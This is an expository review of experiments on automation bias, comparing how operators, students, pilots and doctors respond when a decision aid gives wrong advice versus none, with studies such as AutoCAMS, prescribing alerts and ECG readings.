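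If a wrong answer cuts the search short, people should check less with a wrong aid than with no aid. Clegg and colleagues found that people took the most diagnostic steps when the aid was gone, but they had no control group. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) made the comparison in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, with 120 medical students who prescribed drugs for invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases, warning software flagged the dangerous drug. In others, it missed that drug and flagged a safe one instead. In the rest, the software was off and the students knew it. They could open a drug reference at any time.

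Students who used the reference spent 34.0 percent of their time in it when the software was off, 26.6 percent when it was wrong and 18.2 percent when it was correct. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software was wrong than when it was off. Students therefore checked more with wrong advice than with correct advice, but less than with no advice. They were prescribing drugs, not controlling a process, and a student who knows that the software is off has not lost it unexpectedly. Still, the result supports the idea that people search less once they have an answer, even if it is wrong.

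### Three routes to a commission error

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways an operator can make a commission error. The operator may not open all the readings needed to test the diagnosis, may open them all without taking in what they show, or may notice that they contradict the diagnosis and trust the aid anyway. The click log shows whether an operator opened all the necessary readings, but the researchers had to ask those who did whether they had noticed the contradiction.

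They did so only in the second of their two experiments, which used the most automated version of AFIRA. Reichenbach and colleagues had already presented this 88-student experiment at a conference in 2010. The groups and results are identical, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The table shows how students came to follow the wrong diagnosis.

| Route to the commission error | First experiment, 18 students | Second experiment, 11 students |
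|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | 7 | 6 |
| Complete check, contradiction not taken in | 11 (this route and the next together) | 4 |
| Complete check, contradiction noticed but discounted | | 1 |

In the first experiment, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had not opened a significantly larger share of the necessary readings than those who followed it, so omitted readings probably do not fully explain the seven errors made after an incomplete check. Small omissions were common even among people who made no error. While AFIRA was correct, the aided students opened 93.5 percent of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall significantly over two hours. An incomplete check makes a contradiction easier to miss, but many people who check incompletely still find it.

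The students did take fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly needed. Manzey and colleagues see this as efficient, because the students learned which readings settled the question and dropped the rest. But taking fewer readings also gave them fewer chances to notice that something did not fit.

The 11 students who opened everything and still followed the aid are harder to explain. The most informative measure was the time spent on each reading. While AFIRA was correct, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who later rejected it. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the students who rejected it spent much longer on each reading than before, while those who followed it kept the same pace.

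Some students may have looked at the reading for longer because they had already noticed the contradiction, so the extra time does not show what made them notice it. The two sets of students had behaved alike until then, so their earlier pace did not predict who would make the error.

In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, which was wrong. The researchers then asked which diagnosis AFIRA had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. Of the five students who had made a complete check and still followed the aid, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been well below normal. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although the log showed that he had opened both.

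Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The three reports of normal flow suggest something more specific than a missed or forgotten reading, because normal flow is what the students would have seen if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right. They may have seen what they expected when they opened the reading, or filled in the expected value when asked about it a moment later. Their answers don't show which happened, although asking at once left little time for ordinary forgetting.

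Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Some of this large difference in recall could come from noticing the aid's error, because a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember than one that seems to confirm what everyone expected.

Even without an aid, people can read relevant information and fail to connect it with the problem they are working on. Wrong advice made this error more common in the prescribing experiment. With the software off, 35 percent of students missed the dangerous drug despite opening the entry that would have revealed it, compared with 46 percent when the software was wrong. In Berlin the unaided error rate was much lower, with 13 of the 14 students in the manual group correctly repairing the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, so the aid contributed more to the errors there.

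Only one student in the second experiment knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway. He could give no clear reason. Yet trusting an aid over one's own judgement is not always foolish. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time, an operator working alone is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, there are two possibilities:

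Aid right, operator wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

Aid wrong, operator right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

The aid is then about twice as likely to be right as the operator, who should follow it. If the readings are so clear that the operator is right 99 percent of the time, the probability that only the aid is right falls to 0.0095, against 0.0495 that only the operator is, and the operator should overrule the aid. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, also point out that someone can follow wrong advice even when using an aid as well as possible. This is a weak defence of the students in AutoCAMS, because the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis and the students had trained for hours to interpret them.

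In each experiment, about half or more of the errors came after a complete check, although the exact proportions are uncertain because there were only 11 errors in one experiment and 18 in the other. Requiring operators to open every necessary reading before accepting a diagnosis would therefore fail to prevent many of these errors.

### How experience changes checking

A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice than a missing one, so the operator's earlier experience with the aid matters more. In the second Berlin experiment, the half of the students who received a wrong diagnosis early on were much less likely to follow another wrong one at the end.

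Manzey and colleagues expected two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis should raise trust in the aid, which should reduce checking. Reduced checking has no bad consequences as long as the aid stays correct, so the habit reinforces itself. In the second, a failure should lower trust and increase checking, and its effect should be stronger than that of a correct diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues had the two groups that worked with AFIRA for four 30-minute blocks rate their trust from 1 to 10. In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. After the wrong diagnosis at the end, it fell slightly below its starting level. In the other group, the early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level. The researchers estimate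 that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

The students who had seen an early failure came to trust AFIRA again, but they did not return to their old level of checking. They continued to open nearly all the necessary readings. People can trust an aid and still check it, which is a good combination for an operator. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people look at.

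The evidence for a gradual build-up of carelessness is weaker. If each correct diagnosis makes people a little less careful, more of them should follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. Among all students, 6 of 44 followed it after 5 and 5 of 44 after 20, and the difference was not significant. The groups were too small to rule out a build-up, and real operators may work with an aid for years. Within an afternoon, though, whether the aid had ever failed mattered more than how many correct diagnoses it had given.

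An earlier AutoCAMS experiment from the same laboratory, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), tested the effect of letting people experience the aid's failures during training. All 24 participants learned to use the aid, but only some saw its rare failures while training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not perfectly. About a fifth of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and they had generally checked less than those who didn't. Because only about five people made this error, the experiment is better evidence that the training improved checking than that it prevented errors.

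The students in the second Berlin experiment had all been told beforehand that the aid could be wrong, so the early failure must have had an effect beyond that of the warning. It may have made a wrong diagnosis seem more likely, or it may have shown them what one looks like against the plant's readings. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations. It also does not show whether an early missing diagnosis would give the same protection, because both of its failures were wrong diagnoses.

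Experience may also narrow the gap between wrong and missing advice. The 2015 experiment by Wickens and colleagues measured only responses to a first failure. If people become familiar with wrong diagnoses, fewer will follow them. People can notice an empty box without such experience, so experience should reduce the harm of wrong advice more than it helps people notice missing advice.

### Attention or the weighing of evidence

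Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes complacency and most automation bias to operators shifting their attention from checking an aid to other work when the aid proves reliable. How much attention they shift depends on the person, the situation and the automation, for instance on how much other work they have and how often the aid has failed. An operator who then opens fewer readings, or processes them superficially, misses the contradiction between the readings and a wrong diagnosis.

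The account can explain 10 of the 11 errors in the second Berlin experiment, all except the one by the student who knew about the contradiction. Its weakness is that researchers usually infer the lack of attention from the same errors it is meant to explain. The prescribing experiment included an independent measure, mental effort. Students who missed the dangerous drug had put less effort into the task than those who found it, which fits the account. But effort did not differ between students who acted on a false warning and those who did not, and acting on a false warning is the closer equivalent of following a wrong diagnosis.

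Strickland and colleagues tested a different explanation in a simulated air traffic control task. Their 24 participants watched pairs of aircraft on a radar display and had eight seconds to judge whether the two would come too close. Each person made 2,400 judgements, half of them with an aid that was right nine times out of ten. Accuracy was 94 percent with correct advice, 89 percent without advice and 73 percent with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, about three times the 5 points that correct advice added.

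Strickland and colleagues explained these judgements with an evidence-accumulation model. In this model, "conflict" and "no conflict" each have a counter that rises as evidence comes in. The first counter to reach a threshold decides the answer. The speed of each counter depends on the display and on the advice:

Speed toward an answer = support from display + support from advice − opposition from display − opposition from advice

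Advice can therefore influence a judgement in two ways. It can speed up the answer it recommends, which the researchers call excitation, or slow down the other answer, which they call inhibition. Suppose the threshold is 100 points, and the display alone moves the correct answer up by 50 points a second and the wrong answer by 30. Wrong advice could then either raise the wrong answer's speed by 25 points a second or lower the correct answer's speed by the same amount.

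| Advice in the invented example | Correct answer reaches 100 after | Wrong answer reaches 100 after | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds | Correct |
| Wrong, slows the correct answer | 4.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds | Wrong, and slower |
| Wrong, speeds up the wrong answer | 2.0 seconds | 1.8 seconds | Wrong, and faster |

In the actual model, starting points and speeds also vary at random, so people sometimes reach the correct answer despite wrong advice. If the advice works by inhibition, they take longer to do so.

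Participants were less accurate and slower when the advice was wrong. In the model, they used the aid through inhibition, which means the advice only held back the opposing answer. This is useful because such advice cannot produce a decision by itself. Some evidence from the display must still push an answer over the threshold. With excitation, strong advice could push an answer over the threshold alone.

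The payment scheme encouraged this kind of caution. A correct answer earned one point, and accepting wrong advice lost nine. Someone who always followed the aid would have gained 540 points and lost 540 in each block of 600 judgements. Participants did not know the exact weights, but they knew that accepting wrong advice carried the largest penalty. People who face a smaller penalty, or a busier screen, might base their answers directly on the advice.

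In the model, wrong advice should be worse than none because it counts against the correct answer, so the person has to overcome it. Without advice, both advice terms in the formula are zero and the diagnosis depends on the display. The model alone does not explain why operators who unexpectedly lose an aid do worse than people who never had one, as Wickens and colleagues found. The attentional account explains this finding, because people who have relied on an aid may have followed the plant less closely.

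The explanations differ most over someone who opens all the readings and still follows the aid. On the attentional account, this person doesn't properly take in the contradictory evidence. In the accumulation model, they can take it in and still follow the aid, because the advice slows their progress towards the answer that the evidence supports. In AutoCAMS, four of the five students with complete checks could not report the evidence correctly when asked to recall it, which favours the attentional account. Students who rejected the diagnosis had longer viewing times, but this fits both explanations, since it could reflect renewed attention or the extra time needed to reach the slowed answer.

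Both mechanisms could operate together. In the model, an inattentive operator would get less evidence from the display, so wrong advice would need less weight to determine the diagnosis. The aircraft task cannot establish how this works in a plant. Its participants saw all the information at once, chose between two answers and received feedback after every mistake, whereas an AutoCAMS operator has to decide which readings to open and may stop before the decisive one. The aircraft advice was also wrong in one trial out of ten, so nearly all the data come from after the first failure.

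### When the check is difficult

People check less when checking takes more effort. In the first Berlin experiment, students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 93.1 percent for faults of medium difficulty. For the hardest faults, which also required interventions, they completed 91.1 percent of the necessary steps.

Most of the shortfall on the hardest faults came from students with the most automated aid, who usually opened the readings but left out the interventions. Manzey and colleagues connect this with the aid's design, since it carried out the control actions once students confirmed a diagnosis. Because these students no longer had to operate the plant after a diagnosis, they seem to have also stopped using the controls to test whether the diagnosis was right. However, the differences between types of fault are only a few percentage points, and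 students with the most automated aid were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, looked for the same pattern across fields. From 890 papers they selected 40 in which people could do the task by hand and check whether the automation was correct, then rated how complex the checking was in each task. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically ones that involved diagnosis and complex checking, although many researchers had believed it arises only when people do several things at once. They concluded that the mental load of the decision matters, and that designers might reduce bias by reducing that load.

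The conclusion is plausible for process control, where an operator has to combine several readings to test a diagnosis. But it comes from comparing studies that also differed in their participants, aids and definitions of bias. Few of the 40 papers reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

The prescribing experiment varied complexity directly. Simple cases had three drugs and three additional facts about the patient, and complex cases had eight drugs and nine facts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which first reported the experiment, found that neither complexity nor interruptions changed the number of errors due to automation bias. However, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera's later analysis found that participants spent a smaller share of their time in the drug reference in complex cases (19.5 percent)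 than in simple ones (33.6 percent).

These shares of the median time per case come to about 55 seconds for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight. This rough estimate suggests that students spent much less time on each drug in the complex cases. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple cases may have been complex enough to produce the full bias. Another possibility is that the experiment changed how many things students had to check without making any single check harder. The entry for a given drug was equally easy to open in both kinds of case, and students opened the decisive entries about equally often. A harder fault in AutoCAMS requires more reasoning about that one fault, so the prescribing result does not rule out an effect of difficulty there.

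Difficulty also affects how large the gap between wrong and missing advice can be. An operator with a wrong diagnosis has to reject it and then find the real fault. If people who reject the aid diagnose as well as people who never had it, then:

Accuracy with wrong advice = share who reject the advice × accuracy by hand

In the first Berlin experiment, 57 percent rejected the wrong diagnosis, and 93 percent of the manual group found the fault. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated accuracy of 53 percent with wrong advice. If losing the aid did not impair diagnosis, accuracy without advice would be 93 percent, or 40 points higher. The gap would be smaller for a fault that is harder to find by hand. If only 40 percent of people could find it, accuracy under the same assumptions would be 23 percent with wrong advice and 40 percent with none, a gap of 17 points.

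Harder faults probably also make people less willing or able to reject the aid, which would again widen the gap in accuracy between operators given no diagnosis and those given a wrong one. But that gap can never exceed the accuracy people reach unaided. When hardly anyone can diagnose a fault unaided, operators are almost as likely to fail with no diagnosis as with a wrong one.

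## When is a missing aid as harmful as a wrong one?

A missing diagnosis did comparatively little harm in Clegg's study, partly because the alarm still worked. If the aid misses the fault altogether, nothing on the screen changes, and the operator has no more reason to suspect a problem than when a wrong diagnosis looks like the earlier correct ones.

The formula for accuracy with wrong advice multiplied the share of people who reject the advice by their accuracy when working by hand. A silent miss has a similar formula:

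Accuracy after a silent miss = share who notice the fault in time × accuracy by hand

By this measure, a silent miss is as harmful as a wrong diagnosis when as few people would notice the fault as would reject the wrong diagnosis. When an alarm is showing, nearly everyone notices the fault, so a missing diagnosis usually does less harm than a wrong one.

### Faults without an alarm

Bahner and colleagues measured how often people overlooked silent misses and how often they followed a wrong diagnosis. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, after excluding a 24th who had not followed the instructions for finding faults. The students learned to diagnose and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use AFIRA, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail.

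AFIRA reported all ten training faults correctly for about half of the students and missed two of the ten for the others. The second group had to write down each fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes so that they would learn of the misses. In the 100-minute test that followed, AFIRA reported nine faults correctly before its first silent miss, and it misdiagnosed the last of the 14 faults.

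When the aid first missed a fault, 80 percent of the students who had only received the warning overlooked it, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. The students trained with misses had also opened more readings while the plant seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14. At the second miss the groups hardly differed: 22.2 percent of the warning-only group and 18.2 percent of the other group overlooked the fault. The warning-only group had apparently learned from one miss during the test much of what the other group had learned in training.

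These percentages come from very few people. The warned-only group apparently had 12 members, but 80 percent fits 8 out of 10 and 22.2 percent fits 2 out of 9. A few students therefore seem to be missing from each comparison without explanation. The difference at the first miss is still statistically significant.

About 74 percent of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. Practice with misses had made students watch the plant more closely between alarms, but it had not made them check AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly. During the first nine faults, participants opened on average only 60 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent, and those who followed it had opened 49 percent. About four in five commission errors came after an incomplete check, a larger share than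 in the two later Berlin experiments.

A miss and a wrong diagnosis appeared to be about equally dangerous for the students who had only received a warning. About 20 percent of them noticed the first miss, and about 26 percent rejected the wrong diagnosis. Among the students who had practised with misses, about 82 percent noticed the first miss, so the wrong diagnosis appeared to be far more dangerous for them.

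The order of events makes this comparison unreliable. The wrong diagnosis always came last, after AFIRA had missed two faults. If those misses made students more suspicious of AFIRA in general, even more of them might have followed the wrong diagnosis had it come first.

The two errors also measured different things. A student could avoid an omission error by acknowledging the fault in time, without diagnosing it, but could avoid a commission error only by rejecting a specific wrong diagnosis. The aid's two failures involved different faults, and students have more time to notice a fault that develops slowly.

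Wrong and missing advice could cause different amounts of harm even if they led to the same error rate. When an operator orders the wrong repair in AutoCAMS, the alarm is still red a minute later. An operator who overlooks a fault that the aid failed to report gets no such reminder and may not notice anything until the fault has become serious.

### Practising with one kind of failure

The Berlin laboratory's earlier training experiment had shown the opposite pattern. Bahner and colleagues report that practice with wrong diagnoses led people to check AFIRA's diagnoses better, but not to look at more readings while the plant seemed normal. People apparently learn which part of an aid is unreliable and continue to trust the rest. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, since distrusting a whole system because one part fails would waste effort. They recommend that training include failures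 of every function operators depend on.

A later process-control experiment supports this advice. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with one of three kinds of automation. One was fully reliable, one sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and one sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours and experienced both a misdiagnosis and a miss. Those who had trained with misses showed very strong automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong. In training, they had practised finding faults that the automation missed, but every diagnosis it gave had been correct.

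Across the experiment, automation bias caused many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. This does not match the near-equal rates among Bahner's warned-only students, possibly because a third of the 45 participants had already practised with misses. The training also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test, so participants' trust ratings would have poorly predicted how they handled each failure.

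### False alarms and missed alarms

Wickens and colleagues compare wrong and missing advice with false and missed alarms. Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it is quiet. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang describe two people who both comply with a smoke detector. One leaves the building immediately, while the other verifies the alarm by looking for smoke before deciding to leave.

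In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a smoke detector never misses a fire but often rings when someone makes toast, its owner has good reason to look for smoke before running outside, but no reason to patrol the house while the detector is quiet.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials.

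One group of students had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm detected every failure but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with imperfect alarms knew which kind of error to expect. The table shows how well each group distinguished failures from normal readings (higher scores are better) and how quickly it responded.

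| Alarm | Detection score (d′) | Response time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 |

The group with false alarms did worse on both measures than the group with misses, and worse than people with no alarm. Misses left compliance intact, since they did not slow people's responses to the alarms that did sound. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Even while the alarm was quiet, students in the false-alarm group steered less accurately than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, which was unnecessary because their alarm never missed a failure.

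Students in the group with misses knew that their alarm would miss most failures, so they watched the gauge themselves and overlooked only about 5 percent of the failures it missed. By contrast, 80 percent of Bahner's warned-only students overlooked the first miss after a long run of correct alarms. The tasks were very different, but these results suggest that misses are most dangerous when they are rare.

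False alarms may do more damage than misses because they are easier to notice. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to make both errors equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was present and a green cue that it was absent. After each image, the students were told whether their answer was right.

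Students relied on the green cues when 95 percent of the red cues were correct, but not when only 75 percent were, although 90 percent of the green cues were still correct. The accuracy of the green cues had no effect on compliance with the red ones. The two kinds of error therefore still had different effects when they were equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them check when all seems well.

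The evidence is mixed, however. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but the study found no general difference between the two errors' effects on response times or accuracy.

The practical consequences of an error can also matter more than its effects on behaviour. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a false alarm may only make a train brake unnecessarily and arrive late, whereas if the system misses a person on the track, the train may hit them.

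These results apply more directly to silent misses than to the automation-gone condition, where the alarm still works. Dixon's participants also experienced the same kind of error dozens of times and became distrustful, so their responses are poor evidence of how people respond to a first failure.

People can come to check an aid less often even when it fails repeatedly. Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a marker while an aid searched photographs for people. The students could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs interrupted their steering. The aid missed 11 of 32 threats, and students received feedback after each trial. Yet when the aid reported no threat, they accepted this without checking in 44 percent of trials in the first quarter of the experiment and 65 percent in the last.

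Their detection scores stayed about the same and their steering improved, so the habit did them little harm. They lost at most five points for missing a threat. In a plant where one overlooked fault can do serious damage, the same habit would be much more dangerous.

### When time or skill runs out

A missing diagnosis can also be as harmful as a wrong one when the operator has too little time to diagnose the fault by hand. Suppose diagnosing by hand takes 50 seconds. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis orders the wrong repair after 20 seconds, waits 60 seconds for it to finish, sees that the alarm is still red, and then starts diagnosing. After a silent miss, suppose the operator notices the fault after 90 seconds. The table shows when each operator would order the right repair.

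| Failure in the invented example | Calculation in seconds | Correct repair ordered after |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm but no diagnosis | 50 | 50 seconds |
| Wrong diagnosis, followed at first | 20 + 60 + 50 | 130 seconds |
| No alarm and no diagnosis | 90 + 50 | 140 seconds |

If the process can go unrepaired for three minutes, all three operators order the repair in time. If the limit is 100 seconds, only the operator with an alarm and no diagnosis does. At 40 seconds, none does, and the missing diagnosis is as harmful as the wrong one.

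An operator who sees an alarm can sometimes gain time by controlling the process manually before finding the cause. In AutoCAMS, for example, the operator could hold the oxygen level steady while looking for the fault. After a silent miss, the operator won't start doing this until they notice the problem. Time pressure may also lead people to check a displayed diagnosis less carefully, which could make wrong advice more harmful too.

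Losing diagnostic skill has much the same effect as having less time. Suppose that, after years of relying on an aid, an operator who once needed 50 seconds to diagnose a fault by hand now needs 150. Without the aid, the operator can no longer manage a fault that allows only 100 seconds. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis also helps little, because the operator can't find the real fault in time. It is uncertain how quickly skill declines this far. The Berlin students kept their diagnostic skill, but they had used the aid for only about two hours.

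### What counts as an automation failure

Silent misses do not fit the division into wrong and missing automation. Researchers also disagree about which other events count as automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that both very narrow and very broad definitions limit what models of human performance can explain.

Automation can cause trouble while working as designed. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle responded correctly to this false reading and reduced the engines to idle too early, and the aircraft crashed. On a narrower definition, automation fails only when the automation itself breaks. Critics of an earlier nuclear-simulator experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson had objected that its fault was in a relief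 valve and not in the automation.

A broad definition of automation failure also includes automation that works as its designer intended but not as the user expected. This covers real problems, such as an autopilot that changes mode without the pilot noticing, but it also counts an autopilot as having failed whenever a student pilot misunderstands it. If the term covers every misunderstanding, it no longer helps researchers decide which failures to compare.

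Skraaning and Jamieson propose a classification between these extremes. It separates the loss or malfunction of a function from automation that works as designed but in the wrong circumstances, and from automation whose behaviour operators can't follow. It puts mistakes by operators and organisations in a separate group. Critics reply that there is little evidence that people respond differently to these types.

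Other researchers would frame automation failures differently. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose an additional classification that distinguishes skills, rules and knowledge. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to study failures within a whole system of people and machines.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, emphasizes how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed. This view helps explain the difference between an empty diagnosis box and a silent miss. It explains less about wrong diagnoses, because an aid can't display an error it hasn't detected.

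Dividing failures into wrong and missing advice leaves out advice that is only partly right or comes too late. An aid may name the right fault but recommend the wrong repair, or name one fault when there are two. A recommendation can also be hard to classify as right or wrong. For example, advice to shut down a plant because of a possible fault depends on how the aid's designers weighed lost production against the risk of damage, and the operator may reasonably weigh them differently.

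Bad sensor data can also prevent operators from catching wrong advice when they check it. Suppose a defective tank sensor feeds both the aid and the operator's display, and the aid names the wrong fault as a result. The displayed reading then appears to confirm the diagnosis. Even an operator who checks every reading and interprets it correctly could order the wrong repair.

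## Does the difference hold for professionals and in other fields?

Many of the people who faced wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS were students with a few hours of training. Professionals know their systems better and should spot a contradiction more easily, but they may also have grown used to correct advice over the years. Experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors help show which matters more if they include both wrong advice and people working without the aid. These experiments can measure the harm from wrong advice, but most provide little evidence about an aid that unexpectedly gives no diagnosis, because the people without the aid had never had it or knew it was off.

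### Pilots and air traffic controllers

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

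| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Never had the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 events with no prompt | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |

Skitka did not compare the groups on wrong prompts, because people without an aid had no prompts to follow. The last figure in the table is the control group's total score, 83.7 out of 100, minus the other two rows. It probably makes that group look better than it was, because one kind of wrong prompt reported a gauge in its red zone when it was not, and someone without the aid would respond correctly by doing nothing.

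The difference between missing and wrong prompts within the aided group does not depend on this figure. Participants handled 59 percent of the events correctly when the prompt was missing and 35 percent when it was wrong. The missing prompts were silent misses, the more dangerous kind, because no separate alarm drew attention to the gauges. Even so, wrong advice did more harm. The aid was still worth having, because the benefit on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the losses on the other 12.

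Professional crews often work in pairs, but when Skitka tested 144 students, those who flew with a co-pilot did not differ significantly from those who flew alone, either in following wrong prompts or in missing unannounced events. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong prompts and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt did not help either. Only training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong prompts followed (2.59, against 3.84 after the usual training), and it did not reduce the number of missed events. Skitka adds that a companion study with two-person crews of real pilots also found automation bias.

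*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) measures the harm to professionals more directly, in an experiment on aircraft icing. Ice on the wing calls for a different response from ice on the tail, and a pilot who chooses the wrong one may stall the aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder assigned 27 pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed them what to do. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause.

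The aid was right 70 percent of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the experiment as part of a larger project on icing, report that pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without the aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. If these rates held for all the approaches, pilots with the aid would have stalled in about 39 percent of them (0.70 × 18 + 0.30 × 89), more often than pilots without it. With only nine pilots in each group, the exact rates are uncertain, but a rise from 30 to 89 percent is very large.

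Wrong information misled these commercial pilots even though they could feel the aircraft's behaviour. The harm was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. No pilot lost an aid they had come to rely on, so the experiment compares wrong advice with never having had the aid.

One study of air traffic controllers hints at the opposite. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, and that imperfect automation significantly worsened their performance. Automation prone to misses tended to be worse than automation prone to false alarms, but the trend was only marginal. A controller can check a false alarm by looking at the two aircraft it names, whereas finding a missed conflict means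 searching the whole display. The trend therefore fits the earlier evidence that silent misses can be as dangerous as wrong advice, but it does not apply to an aid that goes blank while an alarm is showing.

### Prescriptions, heart traces and mammograms

Medical experiments often have a baseline without the aid, because researchers can show the same case with and without computer advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports error rates for the 120 medical students in the later analysis of drug reference use. With the warning software off, they missed the dangerous drug in 49.1 percent of cases. When the software correctly warned them, they missed it in 8.3 percent. When the software flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed the dangerous drug in 77.8 percent. With the false warning, they also withheld the safe drug in 64.3 percent of cases, compared with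 7.4 percent when the software was off.

Correct warnings lowered the rate of missed drugs by 41 percentage points, while faulty software raised it by 29. The harm from wrong advice therefore does not always exceed the benefit of correct advice. Half of the students' unaided answers were wrong, so correct advice had a lot of room to help.

The students' results also suggest how much it matters whether people know that the aid is absent. In both the first and the third condition, they saw no warning about the dangerous drug. They missed the drug in about half the cases when they knew the software was off, but in more than three quarters when they thought it was checking. The false warning about another drug may have contributed by distracting them. Some students had used the software before they worked without it, so for them the aid had been taken away, but they were told about this and could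 prepare to do the checking themselves.

Drawing on a health-care case study of alerting systems, Alberdi (2009) argues that calling such omissions "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make them, and that training and new procedures do not address every cause.

Computers have long been used to read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, and their readings are often wrong. *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making* (2009) describes a trial with 105 doctors in specialist training. After hearing a short case history, each doctor interpreted one trace and chose a treatment. Some had a printed computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a sudden lack of blood supply to the heart muscle. The others had no computer reading.

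The computer's wrong reading did not change how the doctors interpreted the trace, but 30 percent of those who had it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore the blood supply, compared with 10 percent of those without it. Among doctors who saw ischemia in the trace, 54 percent recommended the procedure with the wrong reading and 25 percent without it. The computer may have made these doctors more confident in their own interpretation. An experiment that recorded only diagnoses would have found no harm. AutoCAMS avoids this problem because it records which repair the operator orders. The trial used a single trace, so we cannot tell from it how large the effect would be for other patients.

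*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) also found that a single wrong proposal substantially reduced people's accuracy in reading electrocardiograms, although proposals raised accuracy overall. Readers' confidence was poorly related to their accuracy, so their own doubts would not have been a reliable warning.

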